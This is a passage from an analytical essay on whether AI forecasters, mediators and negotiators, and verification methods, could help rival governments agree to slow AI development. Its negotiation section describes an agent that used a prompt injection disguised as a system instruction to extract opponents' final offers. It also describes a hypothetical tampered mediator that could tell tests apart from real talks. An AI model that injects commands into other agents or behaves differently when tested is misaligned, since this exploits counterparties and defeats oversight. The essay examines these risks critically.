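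The scores use the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is about ten days newer than the price in the prompt. This makes the test somewhat harder than Dominus's description of it, which is that forecasters failed to beat the price they were shown. The result also doesn't refute parity, because the human superforecasters also failed to beat the price. Everyone started with a very good answer, since about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and this left little for any forecaster to add.

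FRI ran its own models on identical questions with and without the market price. Dominus calculates that their typical index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price they reached 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price itself. These models had no access to news, so the strongest systems would surely do better than 51.5 without the price. But if part of those systems' accuracy comes from the market, they will lose that part on questions about a pause in AI development, which are unlikely to have a busy market.

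Some evidence suggests that AI adds information of its own. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another startup, FutureSearch, gained 6% on $100,000 in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the market price. These cases are hard to weigh because people who lost money are less likely to publicize their results. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't have come close to the Pros by copying them.

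Other evidence is less favourable. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from a little-known group, reports that superforecasters add much more information to the market price than models do, but it has only one round of human forecasts. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market, whereas superforecasters have consistently beaten it. According to the AI's explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

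### What a decision to pause requires

In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the choice between racing and waiting depends on how likely human extinction is if one country builds superintelligence first, if its rival does, and if neither rushes. The odds in the example are made up, but governments would need real estimates. Each estimate is conditional on what the countries do, covers many years and concerns something that has never happened.

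Most tests of AI forecasters cover months. The Metaculus Cup covers about four, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge on forecasts that span years. Nobody has been able to test this rigorously, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but the forecasters were human. The article suggests that the ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next.

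AI systems readily answer long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes of research, the system put the chance at 7% and gave sensible reasons, such as the number of different viruses that cause colds. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* (December 2026) describes trying a new Metaculus tool on whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool may be as good as any person at this question, but it has no track record on such questions to show that.

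Conditional questions, such as "If the two governments pause, will a rogue project overtake them within five years?", pose a separate difficulty because researchers can score the forecasts only if the condition comes true. If they collect 100 such questions and each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, they will never be able to score the forecasts for about 90 of them.

FRI tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The only account of this test seems to be a second-hand one in Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures. The models appeared not to fully understand what a condition was. FRI's experts expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. A year later they still thought AI was worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and they would not guess whether it was better or worse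 than an average smart person. They were working on a new benchmark.

### From "if we pause" to "because we pause"

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win the next election. The forecast might be true only because a bad economy makes them more likely to win, in which case voting for them would not harm the economy.

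A pause could easily produce the same error, because governments are more likely to agree to one after a frightening accident. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance that governments pause | Chance of catastrophe with a pause | Chance of catastrophe without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| No such accident | 80% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

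In this example, a pause halves the danger whether or not there has been an accident. But most pauses happen after an accident, when the danger is higher. A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore give a 14% chance of catastrophe if governments pause and 6% if they don't. A minister who took the difference as the effect of pausing would wrongly conclude that pausing more than doubles the risk. To find the real effect, the forecaster has to compare the options across the same mix of situations. The chance of catastrophe is then 5.6% if governments always pause and 11.2% if they never do.

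AI might be better suited than people to this kind of work. A forecaster can add more background conditions, such as whether an accident has happened or one country has a large lead, and estimate the result for every combination. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but using an AI to estimate them all may only cost more money. At least one company already tries something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, although nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters, and it may be hard to know which conditions matter in a new situation.

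*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes how FRI tests causal forecasts with a benchmark built on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build rival empires. AI players start a game, and the researchers stop it partway through and write a report on the state of the world. A forecaster reads the report and predicts what will happen, for instance whether the Romans will have more money in 120 turns' time. The researchers then let the game continue. They can also go back to the same moment, change one thing and play on, which no one can do with a real treaty, so they see what happens both with and without the change.

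Freeciv is much simpler than international politics, but Astral Codex Ten argues that it could still show how much accuracy AI loses when moving from ordinary to causal questions, since the loss may be similar in the real world. *ForecastBench-Sim* does not settle whether the loss is similar, and *CivWorldBench* (2026), which also uses Freeciv, warns that good performance on its benchmark does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

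*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) finds, according to its subtitle, that more capable language models "make worse forecasts when it matters most". It uses the same kind of game, where trends usually continue but a war, a conquest or a change of regime sometimes interrupts them. A model that is too sure of the trend forecasts badly when this happens. If the finding carries over to real events, it matters a great deal for restraint, because the sudden collapse of an agreement and an AI escaping control would both be interruptions of this kind.

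### Forecasts about AI itself

Companies and governments also need to know what the next AI system will be able to do. This should be easier to forecast, because the answers arrive within months or a few years, but forecasters have a poor record on it. In 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous math problems) that year, and Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures. A 5% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

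Forecasts about ForecastBench itself are another example. Good Judgment reports that in a survey FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. FRI announced likely parity five months later. Parity is less than a clear win, so these forecasts could still prove right, but FRI's straight-line extrapolation came much closer to the date of likely parity.

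One explanation is bad luck. Advances in AI tend to come together, so a string of failures may be one mistake repeated across many questions. Another is that good forecasters' usual method works badly for AI. They start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, but people who trusted a big idea, such as steady gains from more computing power, have predicted AI progress better. If the problem was bad luck, forecasts could soon be reliable again, but if it was the method, an AI that learned it may keep underestimating the danger until developers train it differently.

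There doesn't seem to be a quick fix. Astral Codex Ten asked FRI's experts whether it helps to tell an AI to assume that very advanced AI will arrive soon and forecast from there. They said it doesn't, because the AI raises its estimates on every question about AI without thinking through the consequences.

A catastrophe would come too late to be a useful test of forecasts of catastrophic risk, and if none happens, forecasts of 2% and 20% could both have been reasonable. Forecasters can instead look for earlier events that would change their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute worked on this approach in 2022 and 2023, arranging questions about AI in "conditional trees".

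Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, and the chance that a company will catch an AI trying to escape its control by 2030 at 20%. The forecaster would raise the catastrophe estimate to 30% if a company caught one and lower it to 5% if none did. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% plus 0.8 × 5% is 10%. In 2030 people can score the 20% forecast against what happened, but not the 30% and 5% estimates, which link the warning sign to the risk of catastrophe. Two governments could agree on how likely the warning sign is and still disagree about whether it would justify a pause.

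### Would rivals trust the same forecaster?

An AI forecaster that both sides trusted could be very useful in a stag hunt, where each country is willing to wait if it expects the other to. It could give them a common estimate of the danger and of the chance that each will keep its word. But there seems to be no good evidence on whether rival governments would accept one, and early signs point to separate systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, and that a founder of Preseen is a little scared that Russia or China may have better systems.

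A public record of accuracy would help, but it would not rule out tampering. Suppose a company supplies an AI forecaster to two governments, and its own government secretly makes the company lower the forecaster's estimate on one crucial question from 40% to 30%. If the event happens, the change worsens the Brier score on that question by 0.13, but the average over 1,000 questions by only 0.00013. That is far smaller than the 0.02 gap that once separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters, and the other government could not detect it from the scores. If the question is about the effect of a pause, there may never be an outcome to score.

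It might be easier for each government to run its own forecaster and compare answers. Cost is a minor obstacle, since FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast that takes ten minutes, while human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. AI forecasters also write out their reasoning, so officials can find the assumption on which two forecasts differ and debate it. Agreement between two systems is stronger evidence when they have different developers and different data, because two products that run on the same language model could easily share a mistake.

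Governments would probably keep some of their evidence secret, however, and two forecasters with different evidence should sometimes disagree. Forecasts about a rival's behaviour can also affect that behaviour. If one government's system estimates a 40% chance that its rival is secretly racing, that government may start racing as a precaution. The rival may notice and do the same, even if it had intended to wait.

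## Can AI help rivals reach an agreement?

Two governments that agree about a danger still have to agree on what each will give up. AI already does parts of this work well in experiments, but most participants were volunteers who had little to gain by lying. There seems to be no public evidence that AI has helped rival states settle anything important.

AI could help rivals reach an agreement in three ways. A facilitator helps a group find a position that all its members can accept. A delegate bargains for one party and tries to get it a good deal. A mediator works for all the parties, and may hear secrets from each that it must keep from the others. Forethought ranks its coordination tools roughly by how achievable they are with present technology, and puts facilitation first. Delegates and mediators come next, as two parts of one system for automated negotiation.

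### Finding common ground in a group

The best-studied AI facilitator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that member wrote. Software counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning drafts. Members then rank these themselves and criticise the favourite, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a new set.

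*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper on the same system, says the simulated election contributes most to how much groups like the statements. Using rankings also limits one kind of manipulation, because members could gain influence by exaggerating if the software instead added up how strongly they felt.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. They offered the mediators a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and they did not get a round of criticism to help them revise their drafts. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, which raised their ratings, but group members still endorsed them more after the researchers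 corrected for length.

The discussions also brought people somewhat closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, which in a group of five is roughly one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. Agreement did not change in separate groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, when a group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, it seemed to converge about as much. The benefit may therefore come from any good mediator who consults people privately, and the machine's main advantage may be that it does this in seconds.

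The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including prisons and asylum policy. They did not move on Brexit, which is probably the closest of the nine to a dispute between entrenched rivals.

These participants didn't have to do anything after endorsing a statement, whereas a diplomat who endorses one may be committing their country to closing a laboratory. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a member who lied could get the lie into the group's statement, and Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. International use would also involve people who write in languages other than English. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that language models may be worse at predicting these people's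 preferences, which would make their votes in the simulated election less accurate.

Forethought judges fast facilitation "fairly feasible technically", partly because language models have improved a lot since the Habermas Machine. It worries that participants might lie or slip hidden commands to the AI, but suggests that letting everyone search the record for abuse may be enough protection. That seems plausible for a town meeting, but rival governments would want to keep much of the record secret, which weakens this protection.

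### Bargaining for one party

An AI delegate reads its client's documents and asks questions until it has a good idea of what the client wants. It then negotiates with the other side's delegate, checks back when something important comes up, and returns with a proposal and an explanation of why it could not get more. Forethought thinks people can already experiment with such delegates, and that AI may soon improve on ordinary human negotiation in low-stakes cases. In high-stakes cases, it sees two hard problems: nobody can yet provide the necessary security, and nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its client's real interests instead of saying what the client likes to hear.

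*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports the largest test of AI delegates, a competition run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Some negotiations were over simple sales and others were over contracts with several issues. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the results are better evidence about tactics than about how well current AI can bargain.

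Friendly agents reached more deals. Assertive agents earned more points per deal but created less value for the two sides together. One agent, whose author had told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, did badly because its opponents kept walking away. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should leave. In an early version of the results, it reached agreement 81% of the time, and the agents it bargained with were unusually satisfied.

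Another agent, Inject+Voss, took the most value from its opponents by tricking them. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it used a message disguised as a system instruction to ask the opposing agent for its opening, middle and final offers, promising that the answers would stay hidden. Once the opponent revealed its final offer, Inject+Voss pressed for it. This is a form of prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text that an AI reads. NegoMate's author had included safeguards against such leaks, so even a weak model could be partly protected. But a government would face professional hackers with months to prepare, and a single leak of its final offer could ruin its negotiating position.

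The competition's entrants wanted to beat one another, but the cases were invented. Companies already use AI agents where real money is at stake. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan. Walmart and a supplier have different interests, but the supplier usually wants to keep selling to Walmart, and either can go to court if the other breaks the contract. Rival states can't rely on continued business or courts to the same degree.

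### Mediating when both sides have secrets

A mediator that knows what both sides care about can find trades that they would miss. Hale and Gratch tested this with an argument over a basketball jersey. In the story, a buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had each side divide 100 points among the issues according to how much they mattered:

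| What the party wants | Buyer's points | Seller's points (average) |
|---|---|---|
| To get a refund, or avoid giving one | 57 | 38.9 |
| To keep the buyer's review up, or have it removed | 14 | 30.3 |
| To have the seller's review removed, or keep it up | 16 | 15.7 |
| To receive an apology | 13 | 15.1 |

With these averages, the best trade on the first two issues is for the seller to give a full refund and the buyer to remove the bad review. The buyer gets 57 points and the seller 30.3, for a total of 87.3. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, the total is 52.9. Two angry people may never find the better trade because each is defending their position on every issue.

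In the experiment, 164 people played the seller and an AI played the buyer. Some pairs had no mediator, some had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, and others had one of 50 novices hired online. The mediators could see both sides' points. The AI mediator was significantly better than the human mediators at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested trade-offs more often. It may also have done more to help the parties realise joint gains when their priorities left room for a trade, but that result was only "marginally significant".

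Participants could earn up to $3 extra, so they had some reason to care about the result. The bonus depended on the points they had entered, which gave them a reason to enter their true priorities. But rivals in a real negotiation often have a reason to misrepresent theirs. A government that badly wants a pause may pretend to be indifferent so that the other side will offer more concessions to get it.

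An AI mediator may be of limited use to parties who tell it very little. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), pairs of AI agents traded two resources in 30 simulated markets, either by exchanging up to eight messages or by voting on a mediator's proposal. With complete information, the mediator came close to the largest possible joint gain. With little or vague information, the agents did better by talking to each other, since they could learn from the conversation while the mediator had to propose a trade from what it already had. The two set-ups also gave the agents different goals and instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of information.

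Forethought's proposed mediator would receive private information from each delegate, search for a deal that all sides would like, and reveal only that deal. A trusted third party might run it, or in high-stakes cases the parties might inspect its code and rely on cryptography to protect their secrets. As with delegates, Forethought says the necessary security does not exist yet.

### The deals that no mediator can save

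Even a perfectly secure and intelligent mediator cannot always get the parties to tell the truth. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this makes some mutually beneficial deals, including some sales, impossible to secure.

Suppose a seller owns something that a buyer may want, and each knows only their own value for it. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale makes sense whenever the buyer's value is higher. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes the price halfway between. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.4, honest answers give a price of 0.6. But if the buyer claims only 0.6, the price falls to 0.5. The seller is similarly tempted to claim a higher value. When both misstate their values, they sometimes miss a sale that would have helped them both.

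According to the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, no set of negotiating rules can guarantee that two sides reach every deal that would benefit both. The theorem applies when both sides are free to refuse, no outsider adds money, and neither side can be sure beforehand that such a deal exists.

In this example, the best possible scheme produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Call the difference *d*. When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a positive difference of size *d* has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gains are:

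- All worthwhile sales: the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.
- Sales under the best scheme: the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

The best scheme therefore captures 27/32 of the available gain, or about 84%. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a value of 0.4 would not trade.

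A more capable AI does not change this, because the parties still choose what to tell it. An honest delegate doesn't help either, since a government that wants to bluff can give its delegate false instructions. Forethought acknowledges such theorems and sets the more modest goal of a system in which lying rarely helps, helps very little, or helps only in situations that are hard for the parties to recognise. This might work because the proof assumes that people calculate their best strategy perfectly. But governments could also use AI to calculate when to lie, which would bring them closer to meeting that assumption.

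The theorem would not be relevant to a pause in AI development if both countries already knew that they would be better off if both waited, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, because they would then know that a worthwhile deal exists. A mediator could propose that both stop on equal terms, and neither would need to reveal a secret. Their main difficulty would be checking that the other had stopped. The theorem would become relevant if one side found equal terms unacceptable, for example because it was behind and wanted compensation, or if a government privately doubted the danger. Both situations seem quite likely.

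### What AI can still add

The buyer and seller in the sale had only the price to negotiate. Real agreements cover many more issues, and AI can search combinations that people wouldn't have time to consider. People missed good outcomes even in the jersey dispute, which had only 48 possible outcomes. Ten issues with four options each allow more than a million different agreements. An agreement to slow AI development might cover the size of training runs, chip exports, inspections, exemptions for medical research and what happens after a violation. A country that cares little about one of these may give way on it in return for something it wants more.

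AI can also greatly reduce the work of preparing for a negotiation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that holds separate private conversations with all the parties at the same time before they meet, then writes a report for the human mediator. Its designers tried it on a conflict between roommates, but large negotiations involve far more preparation. Gabriela Ramos, who worked on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, has said that negotiators had to handle 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and that AI could have helped them map each country's position.

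Handling secrets may be the most valuable thing AI could add to mediation, and it is the furthest from ready. A human mediator who learns a country's final offer cannot forget it and may be bribed or pressured to reveal it. The parties could delete an AI mediator's memory after the talks and limit in advance what it can send to anyone. But they would have to trust the computer it runs on, and each would have good reason to suspect the other's intelligence service of trying to break into it.

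### AI in diplomacy so far

Diplomats already use AI for routine work. *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a December 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists drafting speeches, analysing videos of UN Security Council debates and simulating negotiations. It predicts that AI will remain a tool for diplomats in the short term.

The same centre runs MOVE 37, a project on how AI could support negotiators. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) covers a session in India in February at which the team presented its plans, including live transcription and translation, AI agents that do research, and a way to practise strategies before using them. Humans would keep the authority to decide. Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, named several technical difficulties: the parties change their strategies in response to one another, they misrepresent their positions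 on purpose, and it is hard to define a successful outcome when many parties want different things, which also makes it hard to train AI for this work.

The project now has a new name, and the Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft* describes its aims. The Belfer Center (2026) advertised a briefing in April with a demonstration. The team does not seem to have published a test of its tools in a real negotiation.

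WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reported that researchers were testing whether AI could come up with agreements to end the war in Ukraine. Proposing terms is useful, but it is much easier than persuading both sides to accept them. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes a project in which participants used AI to prepare for climate talks. The AI asked them structured questions, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and combined their contributions. The article calls the experience a success, but the people who wrote it run the start-up that supplied the tool, and the participants were preparing together rather than bargaining against one another.

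So the public evidence includes hardly any cases with both real stakes and determined adversaries. The supplier deals come closest, but Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business does.

### A neutral tool that is very persuasive

A mediator has to influence people to help them. This becomes a problem if an AI mediator is much better at persuading people than they are at noticing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (AI Security Institute and University of Oxford, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI was reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included champion debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

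In one experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. But the donors had no opponent, and giving to a children's charity is much easier than giving up a military advantage. A trained negotiator with written instructions and a team of advisers would probably also be harder to persuade than a member of the public in a single conversation.

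The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could tie with it. Governments could place similar limits on a mediator, but they would lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

Even a slight bias toward one side could have a large effect in an AI mediator that is supposed to be neutral. For example, the mediator might present five good arguments for one country's inspection plan and two for the other's. Every argument might be true, so neither side would find a false statement. The company that built the mediator might have introduced the bias deliberately, or it might have come from the training data without anyone noticing. If both sides' AI delegates run on the same model as the mediator, they may share its bias and fail to object.

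Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups in the citizens' assembly moved towards a position because the Habermas Machine's statements leaned that way, and found no evidence that they did. That is reassuring about the system they tested, but nobody was trying to bias it, and they could compare results across many groups. Two governments negotiating a single treaty couldn't make that comparison. The governments could test the mediator beforehand on mock disputes with the countries' roles swapped, to see whether it treated them alike. A tampered mediator might still pass if it could distinguish the tests from the real talks.

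Persuasive AI delegates may be a more immediate problem, since nobody expects them to be neutral. Officials who talk directly to the other country's AI could agree to terms they later regret, and an agreement is unlikely to last if its signatories feel tricked. Officials could reduce this risk by having their own AI examine each proposal before they reply.

### Agreements against everyone else

Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, let AI companies collude against the rest of society, and make it easier for criminals to organise. Confidential tools are especially risky. Plots often fail because the plotters are afraid to approach one another or because someone they rely on reveals the plan. A secure AI go-between could find out who is willing to take part without exposing anyone, and it would replace human intermediaries who might refuse to help.

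It is hard to prevent AI from helping companies collude without also preventing it from helping them coordinate on safety. If several AI companies secretly agree to delay their next models, they may be preventing a disaster or protecting their profits from a newcomer. Software given only the terms of the deal could have difficulty distinguishing the two.

Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, and that better coordination might be close to necessary for getting through the development of advanced AI safely. The rest of society could use the same tools to organise against plotters. Forethought also thinks somebody will almost inevitably build these tools because they are so useful, so careful developers do more good by influencing the designs early. Some versions already seem safe to promote, such as facilitation that everyone can observe.

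The argument that somebody will build the tools anyway is a good reason to work on safer designs, but a weaker reason to speed up confidential ones, because even a short delay could give society time to prepare. Whether society can organise against plotters also depends on who gets the tools first, and a dozen executives can start using a new negotiation service in an afternoon, while a regulator may need a year to buy it. Forethought itself calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question and asks for more analysis of which versions, if any, are robustly good.

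## Can AI check that an agreement to slow down is kept?

Two governments that sign an agreement to slow AI development must keep deciding whether to honor it, and each will want evidence that the other is doing so. Inspectors could probably verify a blanket halt without AI, by counting chips and confirming that they are switched off. AI could help more with an agreement that lets companies keep using their chips for permitted work, but there seems to be no AI inspector yet that rival states could trust.

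### How much confidence a country needs

In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose the country values a world order of its own at 1, a shared order at 0.75, its rival's order at 0.5 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that it will finish first if it rushes. Its prospects are then:

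| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is worth 0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). This is more than 0.5 only if *p* is above about 63%. A country that is 60% sure its rival will wait should therefore rush, even though both would be better off if both waited.

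The threshold depends on the assumptions. If two rushing countries are equally likely to finish first, rushing when the rival also rushes is worth only 0.35, and the threshold falls to about 46%. If the country values a shared order at less than about 0.56, it does better to rush even when it is certain that its rival will wait, so verification can't give it a reason to wait.

Verification can be useful to other governments without being perfect. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to keep the agreement, and its inspectors would catch a cheating rival 42% of the time and never accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, the government's confidence that its rival is keeping the agreement rises from 50% to just over 63%. If its confidence starts at 30%, the inspectors have to catch more than 75% of cheats for it to reach the same level. Inspections also deter cheating,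 since a government that expects to be caught has less to gain from it. But inspectors have to find a secret project before it succeeds.

### What governments would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into four parts. Governments would have to confirm that:

- Developers trained their declared models, and produced the models' outputs, in the way they claim.
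- The declared models, data and code have the agreed properties, such as passing a safety test.
- Known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

The most concrete proposal for a halt comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt that could last decades. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and measures computing power in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia:

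| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
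| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limit on chips is meant to support the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could not easily carry out a banned run.

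Better algorithms would gradually undo this. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year, close to the one Carlsmith cites. After two years at that rate, developers would need only about a ninth as many operations to match a model that once took 10²⁴ to train, and 16 H100s could do the training in under three months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

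Research is the hardest thing to check. The draft's methods include interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Its designers estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of the most important people. But they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without being noticed. Carlsmith adds that being highly confident no such project exists would require surveillance that is "extremely scary in itself".

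Hidden chips are a problem mainly in small numbers. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and draws a lot of power, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult, yet their own limit is 16.

### Checks that need no AI

The draft would require governments to register their clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips, install cameras and return to check whether any chips had been removed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already does similar work with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The inspectors would then only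 have to confirm that the chips stayed off, which they could do without understanding the software.

People can also report violations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues agree that they are nearly ready, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If, for example, each person on a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87% for a project of 100 people but only 18% for a project of ten. This is another reason a large training run is easier to detect than a small research group.

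Inspectors could limit the connections between chips to prevent large training runs while still letting companies run existing models. When many groups of chips train a model together, they have to exchange updates to all of its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which is far more data than the text they mainly have to move in and out when running it.

Scher and Thiergart calculate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. In ordinary training, each group of 128 chips would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second. Running the model would take only about 85 kilobytes a second, or 1.5 million times less. They also allow for training methods that exchange a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often, which cuts the training requirement to 13.1 megabytes a second. A cap of 125 kilobytes a second would still leave enough for text and would make even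 this kind of training about 100 times slower.

Loading the model through the cap would take about 75 days, so operators would need short periods of fast connection, and inspectors would have to watch the switches. The larger worry is that training methods will keep improving. Accounting for better methods has already reduced the gap between training and running a model from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150, and a similar advance would eliminate it.

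### Proving what a data centre did

A selective agreement needs more detailed evidence, but operators will not want to show a rival their models and customers' data. Cryptography can help. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. An operator who hands over a hash today therefore can't substitute a different file next year undetected.

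Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use this in a design for a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The device hashes the data that enter and leave the data centre, and sends only the hashes to the inspecting country.
2. The operator stores the original data.
3. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility where the inspecting country can't read them.
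4. Computers in the facility confirm that the data match the hashes, then repeat the declared computations to see whether they give the same results.

Inspectors don't have to check everything. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. That chance doesn't depend on how much data the centre handles, but it falls when a smaller share of the records is false. At 0.01%, the same 3,200 checks have a 27% chance of finding one.

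Most designs for verification hardware require a processor that both countries trust, and either country could have tampered with it at the factory. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem with optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light. The operator gets a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, and can confirm that it contains hashes and no secrets. The operator might try to smuggle out results by varying the timing of its traffic or using spare fields in the network's messages. To prevent this, the device evens out the timing and fills those fields with random numbers that both countries help to generate.

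They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a finished device would leave large gaps. It would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out of the building through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the computation itself. Inspectors would have to look separately for hidden transmitters, and repeating AI computations exactly is itself difficult. The device also provides no information about data centres where it isn't installed.

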